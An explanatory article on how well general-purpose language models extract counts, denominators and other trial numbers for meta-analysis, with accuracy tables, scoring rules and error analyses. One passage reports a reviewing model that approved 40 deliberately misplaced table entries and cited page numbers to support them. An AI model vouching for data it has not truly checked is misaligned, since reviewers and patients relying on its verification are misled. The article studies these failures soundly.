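# Extracting numbers from biomedical text with general-purpose language models: accuracy, errors and the role of domain adaptation

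## What does it mean to extract a number from a biomedical text?

Information extraction means converting free text into structured fields, such as the name of a drug or the number of deaths in one group of a clinical trial. Much medical information is recorded as prose in journal articles, pathology reports and dictated notes. Statistical software cannot work with prose directly, so somebody has to read the text and type the relevant facts into a table. Researchers and hospitals now use large language models for part of this work. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they can follow written instructions such as "list the number of deaths in each group".

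One large use of extracted numbers is meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies of the same question. It is normally part of a systematic review, which tries to find every relevant study. Most of the data come from journal articles, according to *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. Reviewers also use trial registers and clinical study reports, the full reports that drug companies submit to regulators, which can run to thousands of pages.

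Disease registries need the same work. In the United States, hospital registrars read each cancer patient's health record and enter the diagnosis date, tumour type and treatment into a standard form. According to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, a local registrar handles hundreds of cases a year, spending several hours on each, and research-ready national data can arrive up to three years late. Staff also read pathology reports for tumour size, lymph node involvement and receptor status. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* describes how these data then go into registries, trials and quality measures.

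### From a drug name to a complete record

Take a sentence from an invented trial of an invented drug:

> By day 30, 8 patients in the cardolexin group and 12 in the placebo group had died; by day 90, the deaths were 20 of 120 and 30 of 105.

The simplest task is to find the entities: cardolexin is a drug, placebo is what the trial compared it with, and death is an outcome. A harder one is to find the relation between them, here that the trial measured the effect of cardolexin on death. Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, describe earlier systems that stopped at about this point. Those systems sorted each finding into "significant increase", "significant decrease" or "no significant difference", and nobody can pool labels of that kind into an estimate of how well a drug works.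 Pooling takes a numeric record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Intervention | cardolexin |
| Comparator | placebo |
| Outcome | death |
| Time point | day 90 |
| Events, cardolexin arm | 20 |
| Group size, cardolexin arm | 120 |
| Events, placebo arm | 30 |
| Group size, placebo arm | 105 |

An arm is a group of participants assigned to the same treatment. The event count is the number of participants with a given outcome, or the number of times that outcome occurred. The denominator is the number of people or samples that the count refers to.

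The sentence contains eight numbers, which are easy to find. The harder task is binding, which means attaching each number to the right arm, outcome, time point and unit. The number 30 appears twice, once as a day and once as a death count, and there are two pairs of death counts for the same two arms. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tests models on tasks that require progressively more binding. The tasks start with single properties, such as a study's sample size, move on to pairs, such as a population and its sample size, and end with records that tie two variables, a statistical method, the conditions and an effect size to one paper. Scores fell sharply once the models had to bind several properties together.

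A number has a definite meaning only when many details are specified. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a trial result by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions. Li and colleagues list five elements for the outcome alone: the domain, the measuring instrument, the metric (such as a final score or a change from baseline), the method of aggregation and the timing. "Anxiety" is therefore not enough to identify a number in a trial report, though "mean change on the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale from baseline to week eight" might be.

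Often the report contains no such number. Xie and colleagues paired each study in ten systematic reviews with each result its review needed, which gave 405 combinations. The reference data contained a reported result for only 195 of them. For many of the rest, the right output is an abstention, which is an answer such as "not reported" or "not derivable" instead of a number. An invented value is a number that is neither stated in the source nor calculable from it.

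Calculating a number that the text doesn't state is legitimate, though it has limits. If an article gives a group size of 120 and a mortality of 16.7%, the death count must be 20. In a group of 3,000, the same percentage fits 500, 501 or 502 deaths. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn reviewers about this ambiguity and add that a percentage's denominator is not always clear.

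### The 2×2 table and the odds ratio

A 2×2 table holds four counts that cross two yes/no facts. In a treatment trial these are usually the arm and the event; in a study of a diagnostic test they are the test result and the presence of disease. The cardolexin record fills one as follows, with the survivors obtained by subtraction:

| | Died by day 90 | Alive at day 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardolexin | a = 20 | b = 100 | 120 |
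| Placebo | c = 30 | d = 75 | 105 |

The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. They were 20/100 = 0.2 with cardolexin and 30/75 = 0.4 with placebo. The odds ratio compares the two:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 75}{100 \times 30} = 0.5$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the arms. Odds are easy to confuse with risk, which is the number of events divided by the number of people in the group. The gap between the two grows as the event becomes more common. In Cochrane's training material, 5 headaches among 65 people give a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083, while 130 people still awake out of 165 give a risk of 0.79 and odds of 3.71.

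A meta-analysis works with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, whose variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\ln \text{OR}) \approx \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}$$

For cardolexin this is 0.107, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.26 to 0.95. The standard fixed-effect method then averages the trials' effects, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The same four counts therefore determine both a trial's effect and its weight in the average, and an error in one count can distort both.

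Yun and colleagues asked the model for raw counts rather than the odds ratio, partly because the models of the time were weak at arithmetic that ordinary statistical software does without error. Their other reason, which is more relevant today, was that a person can check raw counts against the article much more easily than a ratio that the article may never print. Reviewers who work by hand follow the same practice, since Higgins and colleagues generally recommend collecting summary data for each arm and computing the effects consistently across studies. When a report gives only an odds ratio, reviewers can still use it if it comes with a standard error, a confidence interval or an exact P value.

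Continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure and pain scores, need six numbers instead of four: the mean, standard deviation and group size for each arm. The standard deviation measures how widely the participants' values spread. It is easy to mistake for the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. In a worked example from Higgins and colleagues, a group of 25 people has a standard deviation of 5.09, so its standard error is about 1.02. Entering 1.02 as the standard deviation would make the data look five times less variable than they were.

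### What a prompt changes and what training changes

The output of a language model depends on its weights, which are numerical parameters set during training, and on its prompt, the text that the user supplies. Several ways of improving extraction change only the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the document but no worked examples, and the model has had no training on the task. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of worked examples, such as two trial reports with their correctly completed records, which makes the prompt longer. Yun and colleagues tested only zero-shot prompts because trial reports are so long. In their dataset, the abstract and results sections alone averaged about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article. In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of documents, or through one long document, and adds passages that seem relevant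 to the task to the prompt.

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning change the model's weights. In continued pretraining, the model is still trained to predict words, but on large amounts of unlabelled medical text, such as journal articles or clinical notes. BioMistral, for example, is the general model Mistral after further training on open-access articles from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers.

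Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples. The examples may show the extraction task itself, with reports paired with correct records, or they may be general medical instructions, such as questions with example answers. PMC-LLaMA, which Yun and colleagues also tested, went through continued pretraining on medical text and then fine-tuning on instructions. Neither step trained it specifically to fill in a 2×2 table. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning are commonly called domain adaptation when their purpose is to fit a general model to a field.

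### Scoring the output

Suppose that a model reads the cardolexin sentence and returns 20 of 120 for the drug and 30 of 120 for placebo. Three of the four numbers are right, so the model scores 75% when each field is graded separately. It scores 0% when the record is graded as a whole, because its numbers give an odds ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

The second score requires an exact match, which means the extracted value, or the whole set of values, must equal the reference. Partial match gives credit for getting a subset right. Yun and colleagues report both, with separate figures for records that have at least one, two or three of the four numbers right. Xie and colleagues count a result as correct only when all four fields of a binary outcome, or all six of a continuous one, match the reference. They also report field accuracy.

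The field score and the record score cannot be calculated from each other. Suppose there are eight records of four fields each, and 8 of the 32 fields are wrong. If each record has one wrong field, the field score is 75% but the record score is 0%, because no record is fully correct. If the errors all fall in two records, both scores are 75%. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the evaluators counted fields or records. For pooling trials, the record is usually the unit that matters.

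Evaluators also have to deal with models that return too few items or too many. Precision is the share of outputs that are right, recall is the share of true items that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports results on 199 test cases drawn from clinical dictations. The system returned 2,236 correct items and 608 incorrect ones, and missed 485. Its precision was therefore 78.6% (2,236/2,844), its recall 82.2% (2,236/2,721), and its F1 80.4%.

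F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, which keeps a very cautious system from scoring well. One program in the comparison by Xie and colleagues had a precision of 98% for complete results but a recall of only 32%, and its F1 was 49%. F1 can be computed over fields or over whole records. Matching rules also differ. Tan and D'Souza use a second language model to judge whether two differently worded entries mean the same thing, but require counts to match exactly.

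### Why a wrong number is harder to notice than a missing one

An omission lowers recall. A wrong value in a field that has a true answer lowers both recall and precision, so F1 penalises it more. In practice, the difference in harm is larger than F1 reflects, because an empty cell is easy to see while a wrong value looks like a correct one.

Software can find empty cells without medical knowledge. *SciDaSynth*, an extraction tool for scientific papers, automatically highlights them, along with records that its metrics mark as error-prone, but the user has to read the source passage to find out whether a filled cell is right. Range checks catch only errors that produce implausible values. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* measures correctness by the percentage of values that fall within a normal range, so a blood pressure of 128 copied from the wrong visit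 would count as correct. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a review of health-record quality studies, found that 81% of the studies reported on completeness but only 62% on plausibility.

Wrong values also tend to be plausible because many of them are real numbers from the same document. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* describes a model that gave the baseline sample size as the follow-up sample size. Xie and colleagues describe a more consequential error with SELECT2, a trial of clot removal after large strokes. The review required deaths at 90 days, which were 68 of 177 patients with clot removal and 71 of 171 without. One automated system instead gave deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174.

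All four of those numbers appear in the trial's results, and the odds ratio is similar with the wrong counts (0.91) and the right ones (0.88). A reviewer who follows the Cochrane advice to compare the direction and size of each effect with the original report would probably miss the error. But the wrong counts imply mortality of about 24% and 25%, when it was 38% and 42%, and they reduce the trial's weight in a pooled analysis by about a fifth.

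Having another model check the extracted data does not necessarily help. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped columns and rows in a finished extraction table, putting 40 real entries in the wrong cells. The model that reviewed the table flagged none of these entries and cited page numbers to support them.

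## How accurate are general models without any adaptation?

Accuracy has risen greatly since 2024, but many published scores are for models that newer ones have replaced. In early 2024, GPT-4 got all four numbers right for about two thirds of the binary outcomes in a set of trial reports. Three general models from late 2025 got more than 90% of 2×2 tables fully right, though on a narrower task. One comparison published in April 2026 used models from spring 2024, so the test date is a better guide to how current a score is than the publication date.

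### GPT-4 and its contemporaries, early 2024

Yun and colleagues took an existing collection of trial reports, in which medical experts had marked whether an outcome rose, fell or stayed about the same, and added the underlying numbers. Their test set has 110 reports and 656 records, about a quarter of them for binary outcomes such as death and the rest for continuous ones. Each prompt named one intervention, one comparator and one outcome, and supplied the report's abstract and results section. The models therefore only had to find the numbers, not decide which results a review needs. If the outcome's description gave no time point, the reference answer used the trial's primary one, so a correctly copied number from another visit counted as wrong.

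The table shows how often each model got the whole record right. The input limit is the most text a model can process at once.

| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Binary outcomes, all four numbers right | Continuous outcomes, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 65.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16,385 | 29.8% | 28.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32,768 | 16.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 8,192 | 13.5% | 8.7% |
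| Alpaca 13B | 4,096 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 2,048 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 2,048 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 2,048 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

GPT-4 scored higher on single fields than on whole records. It got the two group sizes right in 84% and 83% of binary records, and the two event counts in 75% and 74%. If errors in the four fields were independent, only about 39% of records would have been fully correct, but 65.5% were, so the errors must have clustered in the same records. They also tended to come in pairs, with at least two numbers right in 90% of records but at least three in only 69%. GPT-4 may have found the group sizes and then taken both event counts from the wrong place, and the researchers did find numbers from the wrong outcome or time point among the errors.

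Continuous outcomes have two more fields to extract, and nearly a third of their reference values were blank, for instance because an article gave medians instead of means. GPT-4 also answered "unknown" for about one in five of the continuous values that the human annotators had found, compared with about one in fifteen of the binary ones.

The two medical models' poor scores are weak evidence about the effect of medical training, because PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral could take in only 2,048 tokens, too few for the text of an average report. For models with short limits, Yun and colleagues removed every sentence without a number and split the remaining text into chunks, which can separate a count from the sentence that identifies its arm. The four models with the shortest limits had the four lowest scores, and two of them, Alpaca and OLMo, had no special medical training.

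BioMistral's 3.5% is also misleading. The model answered "unknown" for practically every value and never produced enough data to calculate an effect, so its few matches came from records in which the reference was blank too. A program that always answered "unknown" would have scored about the same. In a separate task, the models had to classify outcomes as binary or continuous from their descriptions. Alpaca scored highest, at 74%, by almost always choosing "continuous", which was correct for about 74% of the records.

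Yun and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Mistral to repeat a Cochrane meta-analysis of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, in COVID-19. The original and both automated versions gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.92 with nearly identical confidence intervals, but the underlying counts differed. For one small trial, the three versions recorded 5 deaths among 396 treated patients, 3 among 193 and 2 among 197. That trial carried only about 1% of the weight, so the differences had almost no effect on the result. Mistral got 16% of binary records fully right in the main test, which suggests that agreement on a pooled estimate is weak evidence of accurate extraction.

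### Background facts and outcome numbers, 2024 and 2025

A systematic review needs descriptions of its trials as well as their results. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, compared how well models extracted each kind of data from 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. In May and June 2024, they uploaded the articles as PDFs through the models' ordinary web interfaces. They ran three sessions, several weeks apart, each covering 504 background items, such as study design and participant characteristics, and 208 outcome items.

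| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error | Outcome answers consistent across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

All three models did better on background items than on outcome items, but different grading standards make the gap look larger than it is. A background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was correct and complete, while an outcome item counted only if there were no problems with its numbers. The outcome averages are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model's outcome score rose to 63% when it was prompted to review its first answer. Most of the outcome errors were omissions rather than false numbers.

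ChatGPT-4o gave the same outcome answer across sessions less than half the time, which matters for anyone who plans to run an extraction only once. The researchers did not control the model version or the randomness setting, so some of this variation may come from changes the companies made between sessions.

A model may also score well because it was trained on an article and reproduces the memorized results. Oami and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on open-access articles, which are more likely to be in training data, with scores on paywalled ones. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet scored slightly lower on the open-access articles (60.5% against 67.2%, and 78.6% against 83.6%). Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on them (32.9% against 20.1%), but with very wide intervals. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores.

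Omission was still the main weakness a year later. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 in April 2025 on 58 complete trial reports from six meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The models had to extract fields including means, standard deviations, effect sizes and adverse events. All three had high precision but poor recall. Prompts that named the outcomes of interest raised recall by up to 15%. The study chose GPT-4o-mini for its low price, so the results don't show the best performance possible in 2025.

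Results in dentistry were similar. In *Accuracy of LLMs to retrieve numeric data for meta-analysis in dentistry*, Caponio, Lorenzo-Pouso and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on numeric outcomes from full articles. They graded the answers by data point, by outcome and by study. Accuracy was very high for single data points, but total errors increased at the outcome and study levels. The four models together invented only three values, all from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 generally left out less data than the other two.

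Some of that increase is arithmetic. If a model got each number right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all six numbers of a continuous outcome right 89% of the time, and all 30 numbers of a study with five such outcomes only 55% of the time. The decline is smaller when errors cluster, as GPT-4's did, but a model that scores very high on single values can still make a mistake in a large share of studies.

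### Models from late 2025 on diagnostic 2×2 tables

The most favourable results for general models come from Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues, in *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*. They tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a specialised system, MedNuggetizer, on eight papers about bladder cancer. The systems had to extract two tables from each paper, one for Uromonitor (a urine test for the disease) and one for urine cytology (the examination of cells in urine), making 16 datasets in total.

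The four cells of a diagnostic table are the true positives (people with the disease who test positive), false negatives (people with the disease who test negative), false positives and true negatives. The papers contained enough information to derive 11 of the 16 tables. For the other five, the correct answer was to abstain.

The researchers fixed one prompt before the test and used it unchanged for every system. It required the four counts and allowed only absolute numbers stated explicitly in the paper. If any cell was uncertain, the system had to answer "Not derivable" for the entire table. Each system processed all 16 datasets 20 times, making 220 attempts at derivable tables and 100 at the others.

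| System | Attempts with all four counts right (of 220) | Tables right in all 20 runs (of 11) | Invented tables (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 (97.3%) | 9 | 1 |
| MedNuggetizer | 213 (96.8%) | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 208 (94.5%) | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 201 (91.4%) | 8 | 0 |

The general models performed about as well as the specialised system. They also scored almost as high on complete tables as on single cells. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 97.6% of cells and 97.3% of tables right. The two figures are close because a failed attempt usually had all four cells wrong or missing.

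The three general models failed 37 times on the derivable tables, and 24 of these failures involved a single paper. Gemini 3 Pro got that paper's cytology table right in 7 of 20 runs. In the worst runs, the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) was off by 25 percentage points, and sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) by 14. Errors this large arise easily when a study has few cancers. With seven cancer patients, moving one from detected to missed lowers sensitivity by 14 points.

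The other 13 failures caused no deviation in sensitivity or the other measures calculated from the table. Most likely the models gave no complete table in those runs, although the paper contained one. This would apply to all six of ChatGPT-5.2's failures on one Uromonitor table. An unnecessary "Not derivable" takes up some of a reviewer's time, but it doesn't put a wrong number into an analysis.

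On the five tables that could not be derived from the papers, the three general models invented one table in 300 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 produced it, but abstained correctly in its other 19 runs on the same dataset. This is a very low rate for an error that is hard to notice, but it is partly due to the strict prompt. Kravchuk and colleagues also tried a looser prompt that let the models reconstruct counts from reported percentages under fixed rules. With this prompt, all three models got every derivable table right in three runs each. But on four of the five underivable datasets, where the papers gave partial information, they attempted a reconstruction in 22 of 36 runs, and five of those reconstructions were internally inconsistent.

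The evidence is narrow because all of the papers concern one disease and two named tests. The 220 attempts per system are repetitions of 11 tables, so they measure repeatability well but are weaker evidence of how the models would do on other papers. The papers also state the counts for the 11 derivable tables directly, so the models didn't have to calculate anything. A cautious reading is that these models can reliably find four printed numbers and match each to the right count when the prompt specifies exactly which four to extract.

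### The same models on broader tasks

Models of the same generation did less well when researchers asked for more varied information. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of children and adolescents who needed a second reconstruction of a knee ligament. Each model filled in 48 fields per study, 384 in all, covering the patients, injuries, operations and outcomes. GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 328 fields (85%) and Gemini 3 Pro in 326 (85%). Both were correct in 315 (82%).

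An answer for a continuous variable was fully correct only if it included every average and measure of spread that the study reported, so a correct mean and standard deviation without the range was only partially correct. A count also needed its percentage. Under this strict grading, both models were fully correct for all of the basic study characteristics, 86% of the outcome fields and 69% of the fields about the second operation. This proportion ranged from 60% to 90% across studies.

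The paper's summary says that at least one of the two models was correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use a second model to catch the first one's errors. In 43 fields (11%), both models were wrong or both were only partially correct.

Scores were much lower in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, which tested how well models extracted 22 variables from 91 papers about artificial intelligence for brain imaging. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the expert reference exactly for 56.4% of the values. Perplexity's Sonar Pro reached 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 51.3% and GPT-5.2 46.5%. The models scored between 89% and 93% on simple categorical fields, but between 3% and 16% on fields that required clinical judgement or information from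 several sections.

Some of those failures came from differences in format rather than misreading. All four models scored 0% on the field for a study's main performance metric because they and the experts represented the answer differently. Exact match is a sensible rule for an integer such as a death count, but when an answer can be written in several correct ways, it measures agreement on format as well as accuracy.

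### Evaluations from late 2026

Xie and colleagues published the most demanding recent test of extracting numbers for meta-analysis in November 2026. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model not fine-tuned for the task, inside several programs, including Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent program that lets a model open files and run code over many steps. With Codex CLI, the model got 165 of the 195 reported results completely right (84.6%), and 86.0% of the individual fields. It also produced 30 complete results that were wrong or had no counterpart in the reference.

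Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of program. With OpenHands, another general-purpose agent, the same model got 71.8% of the results completely right. Two programs built for meta-analysis reached 40.5% and 32.3%. The paper's own system reached 87.2%, less than three points above Codex CLI. A low score for a general model may therefore reflect the software around it, and software built for the field is not necessarily better.

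The 84.6% is not directly comparable with the 65.5% that GPT-4 achieved on binary outcomes in 2024 because the two tests differ in too many ways. Xie and colleagues used different trials and supplied the review's protocol, and the agent could reread its sources and revise its answers. However, the newer test required the model to pick the right result from many candidates, and 171 of its 195 results were binary, so the higher score is consistent with substantial progress.

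In a small study, Farraia, Shree and colleagues at Thermo Fisher Scientific extracted data from ten trials with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, the latter in two settings. They presented the study, *Comparison of GPT-5 Models for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Data Extraction*, in November 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. The GPT-5.5 settings were the most accurate. They matched or exceeded the 84% average that the group had measured for GPT-4 in June 2024, and reached 100% for study and patient characteristics in some publications.

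This result is weaker than one might expect after two years of progress, although the abstract gives no exact averages for the new models. The scoring may partly explain it, because incomplete answers counted as errors, and most errors were extractions that were incomplete or included more than the researchers had asked for. Invented values were uncommon. Extraction took about three to five minutes per publication, compared with more than an hour for a person.

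As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published exact-match scores for extracting trial results with the newer GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Xie and colleagues include a supplementary comparison with GPT-6.1 Terra, but they mention it alongside their results on writing manuscripts. The best current models are probably more accurate than the late 2025 models on the same tasks, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

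### What separates easy tasks from hard ones

Three of these evaluations tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models got more than 90% of complete tables right in the bladder cancer papers, about 85% of fields in the knee studies and about half of the fields in the neuroimaging papers. Differences between the models are small by comparison, so the task and the grading must account for most of the variation.

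Accuracy depends heavily on how precisely the prompt identifies the number. Kravchuk and colleagues named the test, the disease and the four cells in their prompt, so the model had to find a table and read it correctly. A model asked for all of a paper's results must also determine what counts as a separate result and avoid missing any. Omissions were the most common error in several of the evaluations that asked for many items at once. Tan and D'Souza, whose models included GPT-5.2, also asked for every matching record in a paper, and the models' scores were sharply lower for more complex records.

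Accuracy also depends on whether the source text gives the number in the requested form. Radiology reports seem relatively easy because they state many measurements outright. According to *LLMs show accuracy in radiology numerical tasks*, most of the models in one evaluation extracted measurements well, and larger differences appeared only when they had to judge those measurements. Whether the report stated the target value explicitly mattered mainly for the baseline model and less for models that reason before answering. Values that a model has to assemble from several sections are harder to extract, as the neuroimaging results show.

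Missing values are difficult in a different way, because the model has to establish that nothing in the document supports an answer. The late 2025 models did this almost perfectly when the rule was "explicit counts only". When the prompt allowed some calculation, it was less clear whether a value was legitimately derived or invented. The three models handled three of the four datasets with partial information the same way, but they disagreed on the fourth, a Uromonitor table. ChatGPT-5.2 abstained in all three runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tried to reconstruct the values in all three.

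Accuracy depends partly on how specific the reviewer's request is. A request for "the mortality results" of the cardolexin trial doesn't specify day 30 or day 90, or counts or percentages. A request for the number of deaths by day 90 in each arm, with the number of people in that arm, is much closer to the tasks on which general models score above 90%.

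## Which mistakes do models make with counts, denominators and missing values?

Models' most common mistake is leaving out a number that the document contains. When they give a wrong number, they have more often copied it from the wrong place in the document than invented it, although a few evaluations found many invented numbers. Several error analyses report wrong denominators, but researchers rarely seem to count them separately, so it is unclear how common they are.

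### One arm, several denominators

A trial arm can have several sizes, because often fewer people start treatment, provide usable data for an analysis or complete the study than were randomised. Suppose a trial assigns 150 people to a drug and has data for 120 of them, 12 of whom had a stroke. The risk of stroke is 10% among the people analysed (12/120) but 8% among those randomised (12/150). The lower figure is correct only if none of the 30 people without data had a stroke.

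Either denominator may be right, depending on the review's protocol. The most serious error is using a different one for each arm. Suppose the comparison arm also has 150 people randomised and 120 analysed, with 18 strokes. The odds ratio is 0.63 if both arms use the number analysed and 0.64 if both use the number randomised. If the drug arm uses 150 and the comparison arm uses 120, the odds ratio falls to 0.49, even though both event counts are correct and both group sizes appear in the article.

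Real reports give models many chances to make this mistake. Spinner, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Remdesivir vs Standard Care on Clinical Status at 11 Days*, describe a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in moderate COVID-19. They screened 612 patients and randomised 596, of whom 584 began the study and 533 completed it. The arm assigned up to ten days of remdesivir had 197 patients at randomisation, of whom 193 started the drug and 73 took the full course.

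The trial's adverse-event table is harder still. The column for this arm is headed "n = 193", but the rows for laboratory results have their own denominators, including 179 for any abnormality, 177 for one liver enzyme and 175 for another. The first enzyme was raised in 57 patients, which is 32% of the 177 with a result. Using the 193 from the column heading would give 30%.

Several evaluations found that models have trouble with participant numbers. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude correctly extracted 94.8% of 1,873 items from ten trials. Its main errors were in numbers of participants, particularly the number excluded before randomisation. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B for the participants and groups in 21 public health studies. The answer was fully accurate for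 only five studies and had a major error for six. This field also covered demographic details, so errors in those could also make an answer inaccurate.

Yun and colleagues describe group size as a common source of error when an article reports different sizes for different outcomes, for instance because some analyses include only the people who finished the study. For continuous outcomes, GPT-4 got the comparator's group size right in 69% of records, slightly below its accuracy on the means and standard deviations.

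### Percentages, counts and repeated events

Many articles give only a percentage where a meta-analysis needs a count. In one trial from the test set of Yun and colleagues, investigators randomised 40 patients to chemotherapy with or without the drug amifostine. Severe mouth inflammation occurred in 25% of patients without amifostine and in none with it. The reference answer was 5 of 20 and 0 of 20. GPT-4 gave 25 and 0 events, and "unknown" for both group sizes.

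The model copied a percentage, 25, as a count and also failed to work out the group sizes. If it had filled in the group size of 20, a check that events do not exceed it would have caught the first mistake. The "unknown" is more defensible than the 25 because the text supplied only the total of 40, and the reference answer depends on assuming that the two groups were equal.

Mistral made a similar mistake with a trial of two sedatives. It copied percentages as counts, recording 7.5 agitated patients out of 40 in one arm and 25 out of 40 in the other. Software can easily reject 7.5 because it isn't a whole number, but 25 out of 40 is a plausible count.

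Another mistake is to confuse the number of events with the number of patients who had one. If 10 people in a group of 50 have 14 falls, the risk of falling is 20%, but entering the 14 falls as if they were patients gives 28%. Adding up the rows of an adverse-event table can cause the same problem. In the ten-day remdesivir arm, Spinner and colleagues recorded nausea in 18 patients, low potassium in 13, diarrhoea in 10 and headache in 10. These counts add up to 51, but one patient can appear in several rows, so the number with at least one of the four problems could be anywhere from 18 to 51. There seem to be no published figures on how often language models make this mistake.

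### Wrong arm, wrong time point, wrong measure of spread

Models can also extract a number that has the right form but belongs to something else. When Li and colleagues tested three models on 58 trial reports, one model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. In another case, a model gave the share of male participants in the intervention group as 10%, which was the figure for the whole trial, instead of 5%.

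Models often extract baseline values instead of outcomes because trial reports often print baseline values in a large, clearly labeled table. GPT-4 was supposed to extract post-treatment scores for activities of daily living from a report of a stem cell trial. It instead accurately copied means of 82.1 and 92.8, with their standard deviations, from the table of baseline characteristics. The reference answer left these fields blank. Yun and colleagues also found that when a report gave measurements from before and after treatment, the models sometimes extracted only the earlier ones.

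Models also make such errors in running text. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared ChatGPT with Elicit, a research tool built on language models. The numbers are small, but seven of the ten errors that only ChatGPT made involved running text, while four of the six that only Elicit made involved tables.

Models rarely seem to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation, according to Yun and colleagues, who give no count. This mistake can still ruin an analysis. One trial in their dataset reported a mean body mass index of 21.07 in 592 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.56 to 21.59. The annotators calculated a standard deviation of 6.39 from the interval, while the standard error is about 0.26.

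A trial's weight in a meta-analysis of mean differences depends on the square of the standard deviation. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation, so a trial whose standard errors are recorded as standard deviations in both arms gets 25 times its proper weight. The multiplier equals the number of people per arm, so a trial with 592 per arm would get 592 times its proper weight and would probably determine the pooled result by itself.

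### The remdesivir example

The trial by Spinner and colleagues was also one of four in the Cochrane meta-analysis that Yun and colleagues repeated with GPT-4 and Mistral. The outcome was death from any cause up to day 28. The trial had two remdesivir arms, which differed in the planned length of treatment:

| Arm | Randomised | Started the study | Deaths by day 11 | Deaths by day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
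| Remdesivir, up to 10 days | 197 | 193 | 2 | 3 |
| Remdesivir, up to 5 days | 199 | 191 | 0 | 2 |
| Standard care | 200 | 200 | 4 | 4 |

The Cochrane version has 3 deaths among 193 remdesivir patients, GPT-4 gave 5 among 396, and Mistral gave 2 among 197. All three have 4 deaths among 200 in the control arm. The odds ratios are therefore

$$\text{Cochrane: } \frac{3/190}{4/196} = 0.77 \qquad \text{GPT-4: } \frac{5/391}{4/196} = 0.63 \qquad \text{Mistral: } \frac{2/195}{4/196} = 0.50$$

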